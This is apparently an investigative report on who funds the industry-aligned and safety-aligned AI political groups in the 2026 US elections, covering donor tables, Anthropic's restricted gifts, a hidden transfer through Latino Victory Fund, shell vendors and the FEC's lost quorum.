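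The empty FEC record is fairly good evidence that, by late June, Innovation Council Action had not bought federal election advertisements or given to a federal super PAC on any scale. The group could still have had money and been paying staff, commissioning research or waiting for the autumn. No donor has been identified. The $100 million is a statement of intent, so it does not belong in any total of what the industry-aligned side raised.

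### Meta's named committees

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has spent heavily on politics in a more visible way, by putting corporate money into its own super PACs. These include the American Technology Excellence Project, which concentrates on state races, and a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Because Meta gives directly and not through a nonprofit or an executive, its name appears as the donor, and it is clear that the money is the company's. Readers may still have to search several places for the records, since committees that work only on state elections generally report to state regulators and not to the FEC.

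The sums below cannot be added together, because money that Leading the Future passed on appears in more than one row.

| Vehicle | Known donors | Known total | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million; Perplexity, $100,000 | About $75.1 million in donations to 30 September 2026 | None for that period |
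| American Mission | Leading the Future, at least $20 million; Lonsdale Enterprises, $250,000 | At least $20.25 million | None known; it must name its donors |
| Think Big | Leading the Future, $24.5 million; Ron Conway, $500,000 | $25.03 million to 14 October 2026 | Almost none for that period |
| American Mission Florida | Leading the Future, $3 million | $3 million to 31 March 2026 | None known |
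| Building the Future | None listed by 1 December 2026 | $2.51 million spent | All of it at that date, though it must name its donors |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future, $500,000 | $500,000 | Over 90 per cent, if it spent the $10 million it planned |
| Innovation Council Action | None | None; it announced $100 million | All of it |

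## Who funds the safety-aligned groups?

The largest safety-aligned operation, like Leading the Future, combines super PACs with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The nonprofit, Public First Action, sends large sums to three super PACs, whereas Leading the Future is a super PAC that has sent a little money to a nonprofit. Public First Action's donors can therefore stay anonymous even when their money pays for election advertisements, while Leading the Future's donors cannot.

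Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists Stewart as the leader of Defending Our Values, the super PAC that backs Republicans, and Carson as the leader of Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats. The third committee, Public First, works with both parties and mostly collects money for the other two. By 2 December 2026 it had bought no election ads of its own, according to Transformer's tracker.

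### The announced totals

Carson told the *New York Times* early in 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million. In April, Transformer asked a spokesman whether Carson had meant money raised by the nonprofit or by the super PACs. The spokesman did not answer, give a current total, or say how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections.

Public First Action later said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so the announcement must predate Anthropic's second gift, on 21 July. If all of this is right, about $60 million had come from other donors, and the second gift took the total past $100 million.

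Outsiders cannot confirm these totals, which may include pledges or the few million dollars that individuals gave directly to Public First Action's super PACs. Leading the Future's claim of $140 million is open to the same doubts, but readers can at least compare it with its super PACs' reports and see a gap. Even a partial check of Public First Action's totals must wait for its 2026 tax return.

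Anthropic says that it has given $40 million. According to the FEC filings that Koltai examined, Public First Action had also sent $1 million to Public First, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values. If the group kept to the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of that $24.3 million was the company's, so it came from other donors, whose names do not appear in any public record. On that assumption, sources outside the group's own statements give some support for roughly $64 million of the $100 million or so that the announcements imply.

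### People who gave in their own names

A minority of the network's election money came from people who gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. The table lists the largest of these donors up to 30 September 2026. It combines the tracker's pages for Public First and Jobs and Democracy with Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Donor | Employer in the filings | Total | Went to |
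|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 | Public First, Defending Our Values |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | Public First |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 | All three |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | Public First |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | Public First |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | Public First |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | Public First |
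| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 | Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 | Jobs and Democracy |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 | Jobs and Democracy |

Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Leike leads its research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The Anthropic staff in the table and a colleague who gave $5,000 supplied $3.15 million, or 64 per cent, of the $4.91 million that Public First raised.

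Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, said in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that he gave to counteract the AI industry's political spending. He said the super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had particularly motivated him.

As with the Brockmans, the filings record personal gifts from people with a stake in their company's success, not company money. But Anthropic openly supports the organisation that Amodei, its chief executive, gave to, so his gift was clearly in line with company policy. OpenAI has said that no outside political group represents its views.

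Donations from a company's employees are easily mistaken in these records for donations from the company. The Washington Examiner reported that Public First had received $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI", which would have contradicted OpenAI's statement six weeks earlier that it had given nothing to any super PAC. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the $5,000 under Dillon Bowen, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Other OpenAI employees also took the opposite side from the company's president. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes a split within the company over political giving.

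Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to Public First on 4 May, and the other Anthropic gifts arrived between 8 and 22 June. The committee did not file its report until 15 July. By then it had passed $3.3 million, nearly everything it raised that quarter, to Jobs and Democracy, as Axios reported. Jobs and Democracy was spending heavily to elect Alex Bores, whose primary took place in June. New Yorkers therefore voted before they could learn from the report that Amodei had helped to fund the committee behind Jobs and Democracy. Although Public First's donors were disclosed in July, the people who gave to Public First Action remain unnamed.

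Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million of its $18.49 million in election advertising on supporting Bores, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him. Defending Our Values spread its $7.88 million more widely, with the largest sum, $1.49 million, going to support Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in Texas. Jobs and Democracy also spent about $400,000 in Texas supporting the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found advertisements for both men that did not mention AI. Donors who agree about AI regulation were thus paying for ordinary partisan advertising for both parties, much as Leading the Future's donors were.

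The donors the tracker lists for Jobs and Democracy add up to about $19.7 million, roughly $1 million less than the total on the same page. The committee must itemise its donors, so the tracker more likely missed some donations than the committee hid them.

### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February. It accurately described the group as a 501(c)(4) and said the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations that opposed such efforts, and presented the new group as a way to fill the gap. The announcement did not mention any restriction on the money.

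Bloomberg, the *Washington Post* and Transformer itself all understandably assumed in their articles that Anthropic was paying for election work through the nonprofit. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed that the gift had a condition.

Citation Needed lists six payments by the nonprofit, dated from 17 to 24 February and totaling $5.5 million. The first came five days after Anthropic's announcement. The dates could mean that Anthropic's money passed straight through the nonprofit, but the early March primaries in Texas and North Carolina, where the network supported candidates, explain the timing just as well.

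In April a reporter at Transformer asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted the donation "from being used to influence federal elections". The public learned of the restriction only because of the reporter's question, two months after the donation.

The restriction is a sensible answer to that question, but that doesn't mean Anthropic imposed it because of the ban. A company might prefer to stay out of elections to protect its reputation, or because it has to work with whoever wins.

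The April disclosure did not show who had paid for the $3.48 million the super PACs had already spent. The network's best-known donor had not paid for it. Until that week, their filings had shown only one contribution, $50,000 from Public First Action to Defending Our Values. The next quarterly reports showed six individual donors and at least $5.5 million from Public First Action. When Transformer asked whose money that was, the group said its general policy was not to comment on its donors.

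Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on 21 July, and this time it stated the restriction in the opening paragraph. It said that both donations were exclusively for public education and policy work and could not influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local office". In April its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections. The first gift may always have excluded state and local races, and the spokesperson may have given a shortened account, or the two parties may have widened the restriction. Anthropic's announcements only paraphrase the agreement, so they do not show which happened. The difference has some practical importance because several of the AI laws in dispute are state laws.

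Some later descriptions of the network overlooked the restriction on Anthropic's money. Anthropic's employees are the main funders of the Public First super PAC, and the company's own money may not go there, but Citation Needed names the company as the main funder. In September, Campaign Legal Center named Anthropic among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates" who favour their policies. That description fits Amodei's gift, but it fits the company's $40 million poorly unless publicly praising a politician counts as helping to elect him.

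### What restricted money can buy

The restriction on Anthropic's gift is hard to apply to praise for politicians. For example, Public First Action's New Jersey campaign said that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". No source says that Anthropic's gift paid for the campaign, and it is unclear whether the restriction would have allowed it.

The tax rules probably allow this if the campaign counts as issue advertising. The campaign also ran before mid-April, well before the window for electioneering communications ahead of New Jersey's June primary. But Anthropic's restriction is in a private agreement and could be worded more strictly than the tax or election rules. An advertisement that calls a sitting congressman the kind of leader his state needs, in a year when he is seeking votes, might well "influence" his election in the everyday sense. Only Anthropic and Public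 First Action can enforce the condition, and the public cannot see whether they do.

Public First Action can also run advertisements about candidates closer to an election. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists it as a filer of electioneering communication reports. These reports don't have to name donors who gave to support the group's general work.

Restricted money can still pay for lobbying, polling, policy research, staff, and campaigns about an issue rather than a particular politician. On 17 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* on a programme to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. As public education, the programme appears to be work that Anthropic's terms allow, but Public First Action has not said which donors are paying for it.

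The gifts also help the election work indirectly by raising the limit on what the group may spend on elections. Once spent, Anthropic's $40 million is more than enough to balance the $24.3 million that went to super PACs. It can also pay for salaries and polling that Public First Action would otherwise have had to cover with unrestricted gifts, freeing those gifts for election work. So Anthropic's money does not buy election advertisements, but there would probably be fewer of them without it.

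### Other donors and committees

Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the cycle's races by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). *AI & data centers* (PaidForPolitics, 2026) puts the figure at $26.8 million up to 11 November, against $36 million for the industry-aligned side. PaidForPolitics covers only the three Public First committees, while Curi's total also includes other groups and gifts from individuals such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety research organisation.

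Donors who give directly to candidates are easy to identify, because campaigns, like super PACs, must itemise them. Some have also explained why they gave. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to get involved. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI. Eliosoff feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence.

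Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance with the support of technology workers. It has raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), but the combined figure does not show how much each raised, which blurs the line between disclosed and undisclosed money. The super PAC held less than $400,000 at the end of June. In mid-October it reported $1.65 million in new donations, according to Hashim and Irwin, who also mention Tomorrow Together, a new committee with $4 million in announced spending.

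You Can Push Back, a pro-regulation super PAC, is a simpler case. Voters who see its advertisements can look up the committee and find that Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backs it, just as they can look up Leading the Future and find the Brockmans.

The network has also funded a super PAC outside its own three. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was running for Congress and had written AI safety bills. They did not say which part of the network paid. The super PAC called Public First had only $478,562 on 30 September, so either it received a large new gift in the following two weeks or the money came from elsewhere, most likely the nonprofit, Public First Action. The recipient's FEC report should list the payer, but if the nonprofit paid,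 the money cannot be traced further back to its original source.

PaidForPolitics also lists an Anthropic company committee, AnthroPAC, with $62,000 in political giving. A committee of this type collects voluntary donations from a company's employees, and the company may not add its own money. The sum is tiny compared with the rest, but it is another case in which "Anthropic money" means money from the company's employees.

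### The older policy nonprofits

Several nonprofits were pressing for AI safeguards before any of these super PACs existed. They publish reports, brief legislators and in some cases help draft bills. Their public tax returns contain little information about who funds this work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson led before he co-founded Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4). Its tax returns and lobbying reports show amounts but not donors, so readers can identify its donors only from the group's own statements or the records of possible funders.

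The Center for AI Safety is known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is a charity, and its political advocacy is done by a separate 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Neither has to name its donors publicly, though the charity would report any large grant to the Action Fund on its Schedule I.

The Future of Life Institute, another charity, organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It has voluntarily named its most important donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it digital tokens then worth about $665 million. Because this gift was so large, the smaller donors matter less to an outsider judging the institute's independence. The gift also enables the institute to fund other groups,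 and its tax returns must list the US organisations it supports.

Encode AI began as a youth campaign and has supported state bills on AI safety. The public can see the size of gifts to such a group but not the donors' names, whichever of the two legal forms the group takes.

Groups on both sides have the same right to withhold their donors' names, including Americans for Responsible Innovation on the safety-aligned side and Build American AI on the other. The main practical difference is that one of the largest funders of AI safety work publishes a list of its grants.

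### Reading the funder's records

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Curi describes it as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups with close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Its public database gives the recipient, amount, date and general purpose of each grant it lists. Someone who wants to know who funds the Center for AI Safety can therefore search this database, which shows general support of $5.16 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023.

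Readers can trace grants through the funder's database only because the funder chose to publish it. Foundations and charities report grants on their tax returns, but when an adviser moves money through several legal entities, a single return may not show all the grants. A grant listed in the database is good evidence of funding, but because the database may omit grants or list them months late, a missing entry is only weak evidence that no funding took place.

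The records also leave out gifts from other donors, so a reader can't tell from the database alone whether Coefficient Giving supplied most of a group's income or only a small part. A list of its grants would not include personal gifts from Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving's staff. The list also doesn't show how recipients use the money. If a group pays salaries with a research grant, which frees other money for lobbying, the grant is still listed as "research".

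Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so people who benefit from Coefficient Giving's grants have some reason to disclose them when they recommend rules that Anthropic also wants. But accepting a grant does not mean taking instructions from the funder, and Coefficient Giving was funding work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

Money that Public First Action and Public First passed on appears in more than one row of the table below, so adding the rows together would count it more than once.

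| Vehicle | Known donors | Known total | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections | $40 million; it announced more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift | About 60 per cent, if the announced total was right and the second gift came on top |
| Public First | Anthropic staff, $3.15 million; Public First Action, $1 million; Michael Cohen, $500,000; Kate Woolverton, $250,000 | $4.91 million to 30 September 2026 | About 20 per cent, through Public First Action |
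| Jobs and Democracy | Public First Action, $15.4 million; Public First, $4.05 million; individuals, about $240,000 | $20.74 million to 30 September 2026 | About three-quarters, through Public First Action |
| Defending Our Values | Public First Action, $7.94 million; Public First, $300,000; individuals, about $160,000 | $8.41 million to 30 September 2026 | About 94 per cent, through Public First Action |
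| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers; the super PAC must name its donors | $11.7 million for the super PAC and 501(c)(4) together | Whatever share the 501(c)(4) raised |

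## How can election money stay hidden when the reports are filed?

A super PAC can file every report on time and still leave voters unaware of who funded it or whom it paid. If a donor gives shortly before an election, the committee may not have to name that donor until afterwards. If it hires a company that subcontracts the work, its reports may name only that company. In the 2026 primaries, a $2 million gift from the safety-aligned Public First Action stayed out of the public record until after the vote, and a watchdog group accused two industry-aligned super PACs of hiding whom they paid. The FEC had too few commissioners to open an investigation into either matter.

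### The Latino Victory Fund transfer

Manny Rutinel and Shannon Bird ran in the Democratic primary for Colorado's 8th congressional district on 30 June 2026. As state legislators, Rutinel had sponsored the Colorado AI Act and Bird had opposed it, arguing that it would stifle innovation. The state later repealed the act and replaced it with less stringent rules. Latino Victory Fund, a political committee that works to elect Latinos, spent $1 million supporting Rutinel and $1 million opposing Bird. Public First Action had given the committee $2 million, and neither group announced the donation before the vote, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

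| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Latino Victory Fund endorses Rutinel |
| 31 May 2026 | Last day covered by the monthly report due on 20 June |
| 9 June | The first $1 million of advertisements appears |
| 10 June | Latino Victory Fund notifies the FEC of that spending |
| 16 June | The second round of advertisements begins |
| 30 June | Rutinel wins the primary |
| 1 July | Transformer reports the gift |
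| 20 July | Report on June's donations due, the first that would name Public First Action |

Latino Victory Fund's notice of 10 June, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), reported the first $1 million as split equally between supporting Rutinel and opposing Bird. Each half consisted of $250,000 for television, $240,000 for digital advertising and $10,000 for text messages. All the money went to Lim Consulting Services of Bethesda, Maryland. Three weeks before the primary, voters could therefore find out who was advertising, which candidate the ads supported, how much they cost and which firm was paid, but not who had provided the money.

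Latino Victory Fund (2026) reported raising only $363,456 in the first four months of the year and holding $912,725 at the end of April. That balance could not have covered $2 million of advertisements, so a careful reader might have guessed that the fund had a large new donor. But nothing in the filings suggested that the donor was an AI policy group.

Reporters identified some of the donors. Six days before the vote, Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) reported that outside groups with ties to the technology industry, including Latino Victory Fund, had together spent $5.5 million helping Rutinel. It traced nearly $1 million to Chris Larsen through his super PAC, You Can Push Back, and found that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy had given $2 million through a nonprofit to Somos PAC, another Latino-led group in the race. It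 did not mention Public First Action. NOTUS's *Colorado Democrats Debate What Matters More* explained the Latino groups' spending by their interest in representation, a natural reading of the names on the advertisements.

The dates suggest that the gift arrived in June. If it had arrived by 31 May, nine days before the first advertisement, Latino Victory Fund would have had to name Public First Action in its report due on 20 June, ten days before the primary. The fund was already filing monthly in the spring, so it did not switch to monthly filing to delay disclosing this gift. A committee that filed quarterly would have had to file a pre-primary report covering donations up to 10 June.

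Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, confirmed the $2 million when Transformer asked about it. He said the group expected Latino Victory Fund to disclose the money in its next FEC report. He also said that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements. Latino Victory Fund and Rutinel's campaign did not respond to Transformer.

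His last point matters legally because, if Public First Action had ordered and paid for the advertisements itself, they would have been its own independent expenditures, and it would have had to report them under its own name within days. The $2 million gift matched the $2 million spent on one race, so it is hard to believe that the donor had no idea where its money would go. But Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel eight months earlier, so Public First Action could have predicted the spending without giving any instruction.

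There were also reasons other than secrecy to work through a Latino group. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told Transformer that such groups can be better at getting their supporters to vote, and about 40 per cent of the district is Latino. The *New York Times* had reported that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, was discouraging the largest AI groups from spending there. That pressure could explain why Public First Action used an intermediary, but it would also have given Public First Action a motive for secrecy.

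The secrecy probably did not decide the race. Rutinel had been the favourite on the prediction market Kalshi since December, and he won by roughly 30 points, according to Semafor's *Democratic group offers Colorado primary postmortem* (2026). But voters were not told that an AI group was involved, which some of them might have wanted to know. The advertisements Transformer found on Google and Meta were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights, so their content did not suggest it either.

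Public First had earlier supported Scott Wiener's congressional campaign in California through a PAC that the technology investor Garry Tan and others also funded. The public learned of that support well before election day, so giving through another committee doesn't have to hide the source of the money from voters. Public First Action could have given to Latino Victory Fund in May, or announced the gift.

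Even the July report would have shown only that the money came from Public First Action, whose own donors are mostly unnamed. Axios also found that an affiliate, Latino Victory Project, had spent another $1 million and does not report its donors, so the source of that money would not have been disclosed at any FEC deadline.

### Super PACs formed just before an election

Ports compared what she heard about the Colorado arrangement to "pop-up" super PACs, which political operatives create shortly before an election so that they don't have to name donors until after it. Transformer had described the tactic to her without naming the committees, so she was not judging the evidence about Public First Action's motives.

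The method relies on the delay between a gift and the report that discloses it. If the committee files monthly, a gift on 31 May becomes public within 20 days, but a gift on 1 May can stay private for 50. The election date determines which gifts can stay private until after the vote. For a primary on 19 May, a committee can wait until the day after the vote to disclose anything it received since 1 April. For a primary on 30 June, only gifts received since 1 June can stay private until after the vote.

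Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark*, published on 2 December 2026, counted 65 such committees in the 2026 elections. They spent about $80 million in at least 62 races before disclosing their backers. One of them, Lead Left, registered on 24 April and spent over $3.1 million in May supporting far-left candidates in two Democratic primaries. On 20 June it reported that all its money came from a Republican-aligned committee, which apparently wanted the Democrats to nominate candidates who would lose in November.

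The Intercept (2026) reported that three new super PACs, Elect Chicago Women, Affordable Chicago Now and Chicago Progressive Partnership, did something similar in the Illinois primaries. Transformer reported that a group aligned with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had sent $5.3 million through two PACs there that presented themselves as concerned with women candidates and the cost of living.

Unlike these committees, Latino Victory Fund belongs to an organisation founded in 2014 and had its own reasons to support Rutinel. Its endorsement was sincere, which makes the arrangement less deceptive in one way. But a voter who looked it up would have found a real group with a public record, and so would have had less reason for suspicion than a new committee with no history would have given.

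On the industry-aligned side, Building the Future, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network, similarly advertised in South Carolina before it had named any donor. But it spent under its own unfamiliar name and did not rely on another group's reputation.

Committees can also keep donors secret by missing a filing deadline. Kentucky 4th PAC spent nearly $6.7 million on a Republican primary but did not file the report due before the vote. Campaign Legal Center complained, and the committee filed weeks after the primary. Earlier deadlines would have helped in Colorado, where the Latino Victory Fund gift complied with the existing rules, but not in Kentucky, where the law already required disclosure before the vote.

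### Two companies formed on the same day

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that American Mission and Think Big had each sent almost all their spending through a shell company to hide who was really being paid. The sums below come from the committees' reports through April.

| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Company it paid | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
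| Total spending | $4,366,188 | $6,715,802 |
| Paid to the company | $4,152,882 | $6,499,447 |
| Company's share | 95.1 per cent | 96.8 per cent |
| Company's other known political clients | American Mission Florida | None |

The complaint gives Summit Ridge's share as 94.4 per cent, but that figure excludes about $30,000 in non-advertising payments. The two companies together received $10.65 million.

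Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Their addresses in the FEC reports are private mailbox businesses in Nevada, one in Reno and the other in Sparks. Campaign Legal Center found no website or public contact details for either. Yet within a few months, Lantern was receiving money for polling, research, direct mail, text messages, print advertising, television and several kinds of consulting. Payments to Summit Ridge included $2,500 for a "bank fee", which is an unusual charge for a media company.

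Think Big eventually spent $8.16 million opposing Alex Bores, and the complaint had counted only about $2.4 million of spending against him. If Think Big kept sending Lantern all the advertising money, adding the difference would bring Lantern's total to about $12 million, before counting any growth from other races. Lantern cannot have received more than about $25 million from Think Big by mid-October, because Think Big had raised no more than that. American Mission also received another $10 million from Leading the Future between April and June, so Summit Ridge's total may have grown on a similar scale.

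Paying a single vendor is not suspicious in itself. Latino Victory Fund paid one consulting firm for television, digital and text-message advertising in Colorado, and super PACs often hire a general consultant who then buys airtime and hires specialists. The reports of Defending Our Values, a safety-aligned super PAC, were more informative because it divided its early spending among several named firms, including Arena Mail + Digital and Del Cielo Media. The law does not require every committee to do this.

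### Real vendor or extension of the committee?

Super PACs must itemise their payments, but it is less clear how far this duty extends down a chain of contractors. In a 1983 advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee could report its payments to a media firm without listing the other businesses the firm paid to carry out its contract.

The FEC based that answer on the firm's independence. The firm was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, and negotiated the contract at arm's length, with each side bargaining in its own interest. It was also free to take clients other than Mondale and expected to do so. In later cases, the FEC required committees to report whom a vendor paid if the vendor lacked this independence or merely passed money to someone else.

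Campaign Legal Center's strongest evidence is that it found no other federal committee that had paid either company, and only one state committee, which belonged to the same network. Its searches would not have revealed work for private businesses, but a firm looking for such work would normally want people to be able to find it.

The evidence that the super PACs control the companies is more circumstantial. Nobody has publicly identified the companies' owners, officers or staff. The shared formation date strongly suggests that the same people set up both companies, even though one serves a committee that supports Republicans and the other serves one that supports Democrats. That would be unsurprising in a network with common leadership, and it supports the claim that the companies are extensions of the network, but proof would require contracts, bank records or testimony.

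Three earlier cases show what such proof can look like:

- Louis "Woody" Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign in Louisiana paid a phone-bank company through its media firm. Jenkins admitted that he wanted to hide the association, because the company had links to the white supremacist David Duke.
- Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, through a consulting firm for which he did no work.
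- Steve Stockman's congressional campaign used a firm part-owned by a campaign official, which worked largely for the campaign and operated from its headquarters.

In the Jenkins and Bachmann cases, investigators knew who the hidden recipient was. Campaign Legal Center has not identified anyone who received money through Lantern or Summit Ridge, so its 2026 complaint relies more on the reasoning in the Stockman case, where the FEC objected to the vendor's closeness to the campaign. But investigators in that case could identify a person with a role in both the campaign and the vendor, and the complaint identifies no such person.

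Leading the Future's best defence would start from the Mondale opinion, under which a committee need not name a company's subcontractors, even if the company is new and has few clients. The network could argue that Lantern and Summit Ridge managed the advertising, took responsibility for the work, and were therefore the true vendors. The argument would be much stronger if the companies had employees who made decisions and negotiated prices. It would probably fail under the FEC's older cases if the companies only received invoices and forwarded payments.

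It might still succeed with some commissioners. Campaign Legal Center had made a similar complaint about payments by Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss it, and in June 2022 they explained that a committee must report whom its vendor paid only when the vendor is "merely a conduit" for an intended recipient. On that view, a vendor's closeness to the committee would not be enough to require such reporting. They also took Campaign Legal Center's request that the FEC write a broader rule as a sign that the existing one was uncertain.

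Campaign Legal Center disputes this reading and says its proposal concerned cases the existing rule did not cover. Its challenge to the dismissal was still before a federal appeals court in May 2026, so the three commissioners' view does not settle the law, but it suggests that the new complaint could fail.

Vendors' identities matter partly because a super PAC is not allowed to coordinate its advertisements with a candidate. If both use the same consultant, the consultant can share one's plans with the other, and the FEC has rules about when this counts as coordination. Reporters and rival campaigns cannot look for shared consultants if the reports name only Lantern and Summit Ridge. Campaign Legal Center has not alleged that American Mission or Think Big coordinated with anyone.

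Another possible reason for the secrecy is that some consultants work for Democratic candidates and did not want to appear in the records of a super PAC attacking a Democrat. Lead Left also reported paying two new companies for its media work, and Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about those payments too.

### An election commission without a quorum

The FEC could do little with any of these complaints. The six-seat commission began losing members in January 2025, when the Republican Sean Cooksey resigned and President Trump dismissed the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, who disputed his right to dismiss her. Allen Dickerson's departure on 30 April left three commissioners, one short of a quorum. Trey Trainor left in October, according to Garrett's (2025) Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Election Commission*. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor were the three who had voted to dismiss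 the complaint about Trump's campaign.

This is the fourth time the FEC has lost its quorum, and the longest. The previous gaps lasted six to nine months, while this one had reached 19 months by the start of December 2026. It covered the whole primary season, when the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million, according to Sledge's calculation from FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

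| Still possible without a quorum | Impossible without a quorum |
|---|---|
| Receiving and publishing financial reports | Opening an investigation |
| Receiving and processing complaints | Approving a settlement or penalty |
| Continuing investigations already authorised | Issuing an advisory opinion |
| Giving general information to committees | Writing or changing rules and forms |

The campaign finance laws remain in force, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes under them, but the law firm Perkins Coie expected major delays in the FEC's own enforcement. The gap also affects committees that want to follow the law. American Mission could not have obtained an advisory opinion on whether its arrangement with Summit Ridge was legal, even if it had wanted one.

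FEC procedure normally lets the remaining commissioners approve educational guides and routine administrative matters. But a motion fails if everyone voting for it belongs to the same party, and both remaining commissioners are Democrats. Garrett noted that this appeared to be happening for the first time.

Campaign Legal Center may also be able to sue the FEC. Federal law lets a complainant do so if the FEC has not acted within 120 days, a period that ended in early September for the complaint of 5 May. If a court found the FEC's inaction contrary to law and ordered it to act, and the FEC still did not, the complainant could then sue the super PACs directly, though this process would be slow.

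Even with a quorum, the FEC would almost certainly not have ruled on Lantern and Summit Ridge before the November 2026 election. It settled the Jenkins case in February 2002, more than five years after the election concerned, and the Bachmann case in July 2017, more than five years after she left the presidential race. The more serious effect of the missing quorum was that committees had less reason to fear a later penalty.

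The FEC still had no quorum on 2 December 2026. The two nominees awaiting a full Senate vote, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, were Republicans whom Trump had nominated in February. Greenwood considered their confirmation likely because Republicans still held 53 Senate seats.

The FEC would then have only four commissioners, two from each party, so every investigation would need a unanimous vote. The new members would face a large backlog with fewer experienced staff, since the FEC estimated that it had lost 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 financial year. The complaint about American Mission and Think Big will not expire soon, because the payments began in December 2025 and the five-year limit on the earliest of them runs to December 2030.

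### Hidden donors and hidden payees

In June, Coloradans could look up which firm Latino Victory Fund had paid for its advertisements but not that the money came from Public First Action, while New Yorkers could look up the main donors behind Think Big's advertisements but not the firms behind Lantern. These two gaps need separate remedies. Faster reporting of donations would have revealed Public First Action's gift before the Colorado primary, and a requirement to name subcontractors would have shown who worked for Think Big.

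No court or agency has found either arrangement unlawful. Lawyers generally consider a late gift like Public First Action's legal if the recipient reports it on time and the donor does not use it to disguise someone else's contribution. Whether American Mission and Think Big reported their payees properly is still in dispute and depends on what Lantern and Summit Ridge did with the money.

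## How were sponsors hidden in campaigns outside elections?

Election law hardly applies to a campaign that never mentions a candidate. In 2026, organisations offered influencers money to post about AI, asked charities to join a coalition, and used a website disguised as a news outlet. Many of the people they reached could not tell who was sponsoring the message. Unlabelled sponsorship of this kind is a separate problem from donor secrecy.

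### The campaign about Chinese AI

In spring 2026 Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, was offered money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. Instead, she wrote about the campaign for WIRED in May. The marketing agency SM4 ran the campaign for Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) in Leading the Future's network. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video, according to a passage of Lorenz's article that Obsolete reproduces. At that rate, the $500,000 publicly traced to Build American AI would have bought 100 videos, ignoring agency fees.

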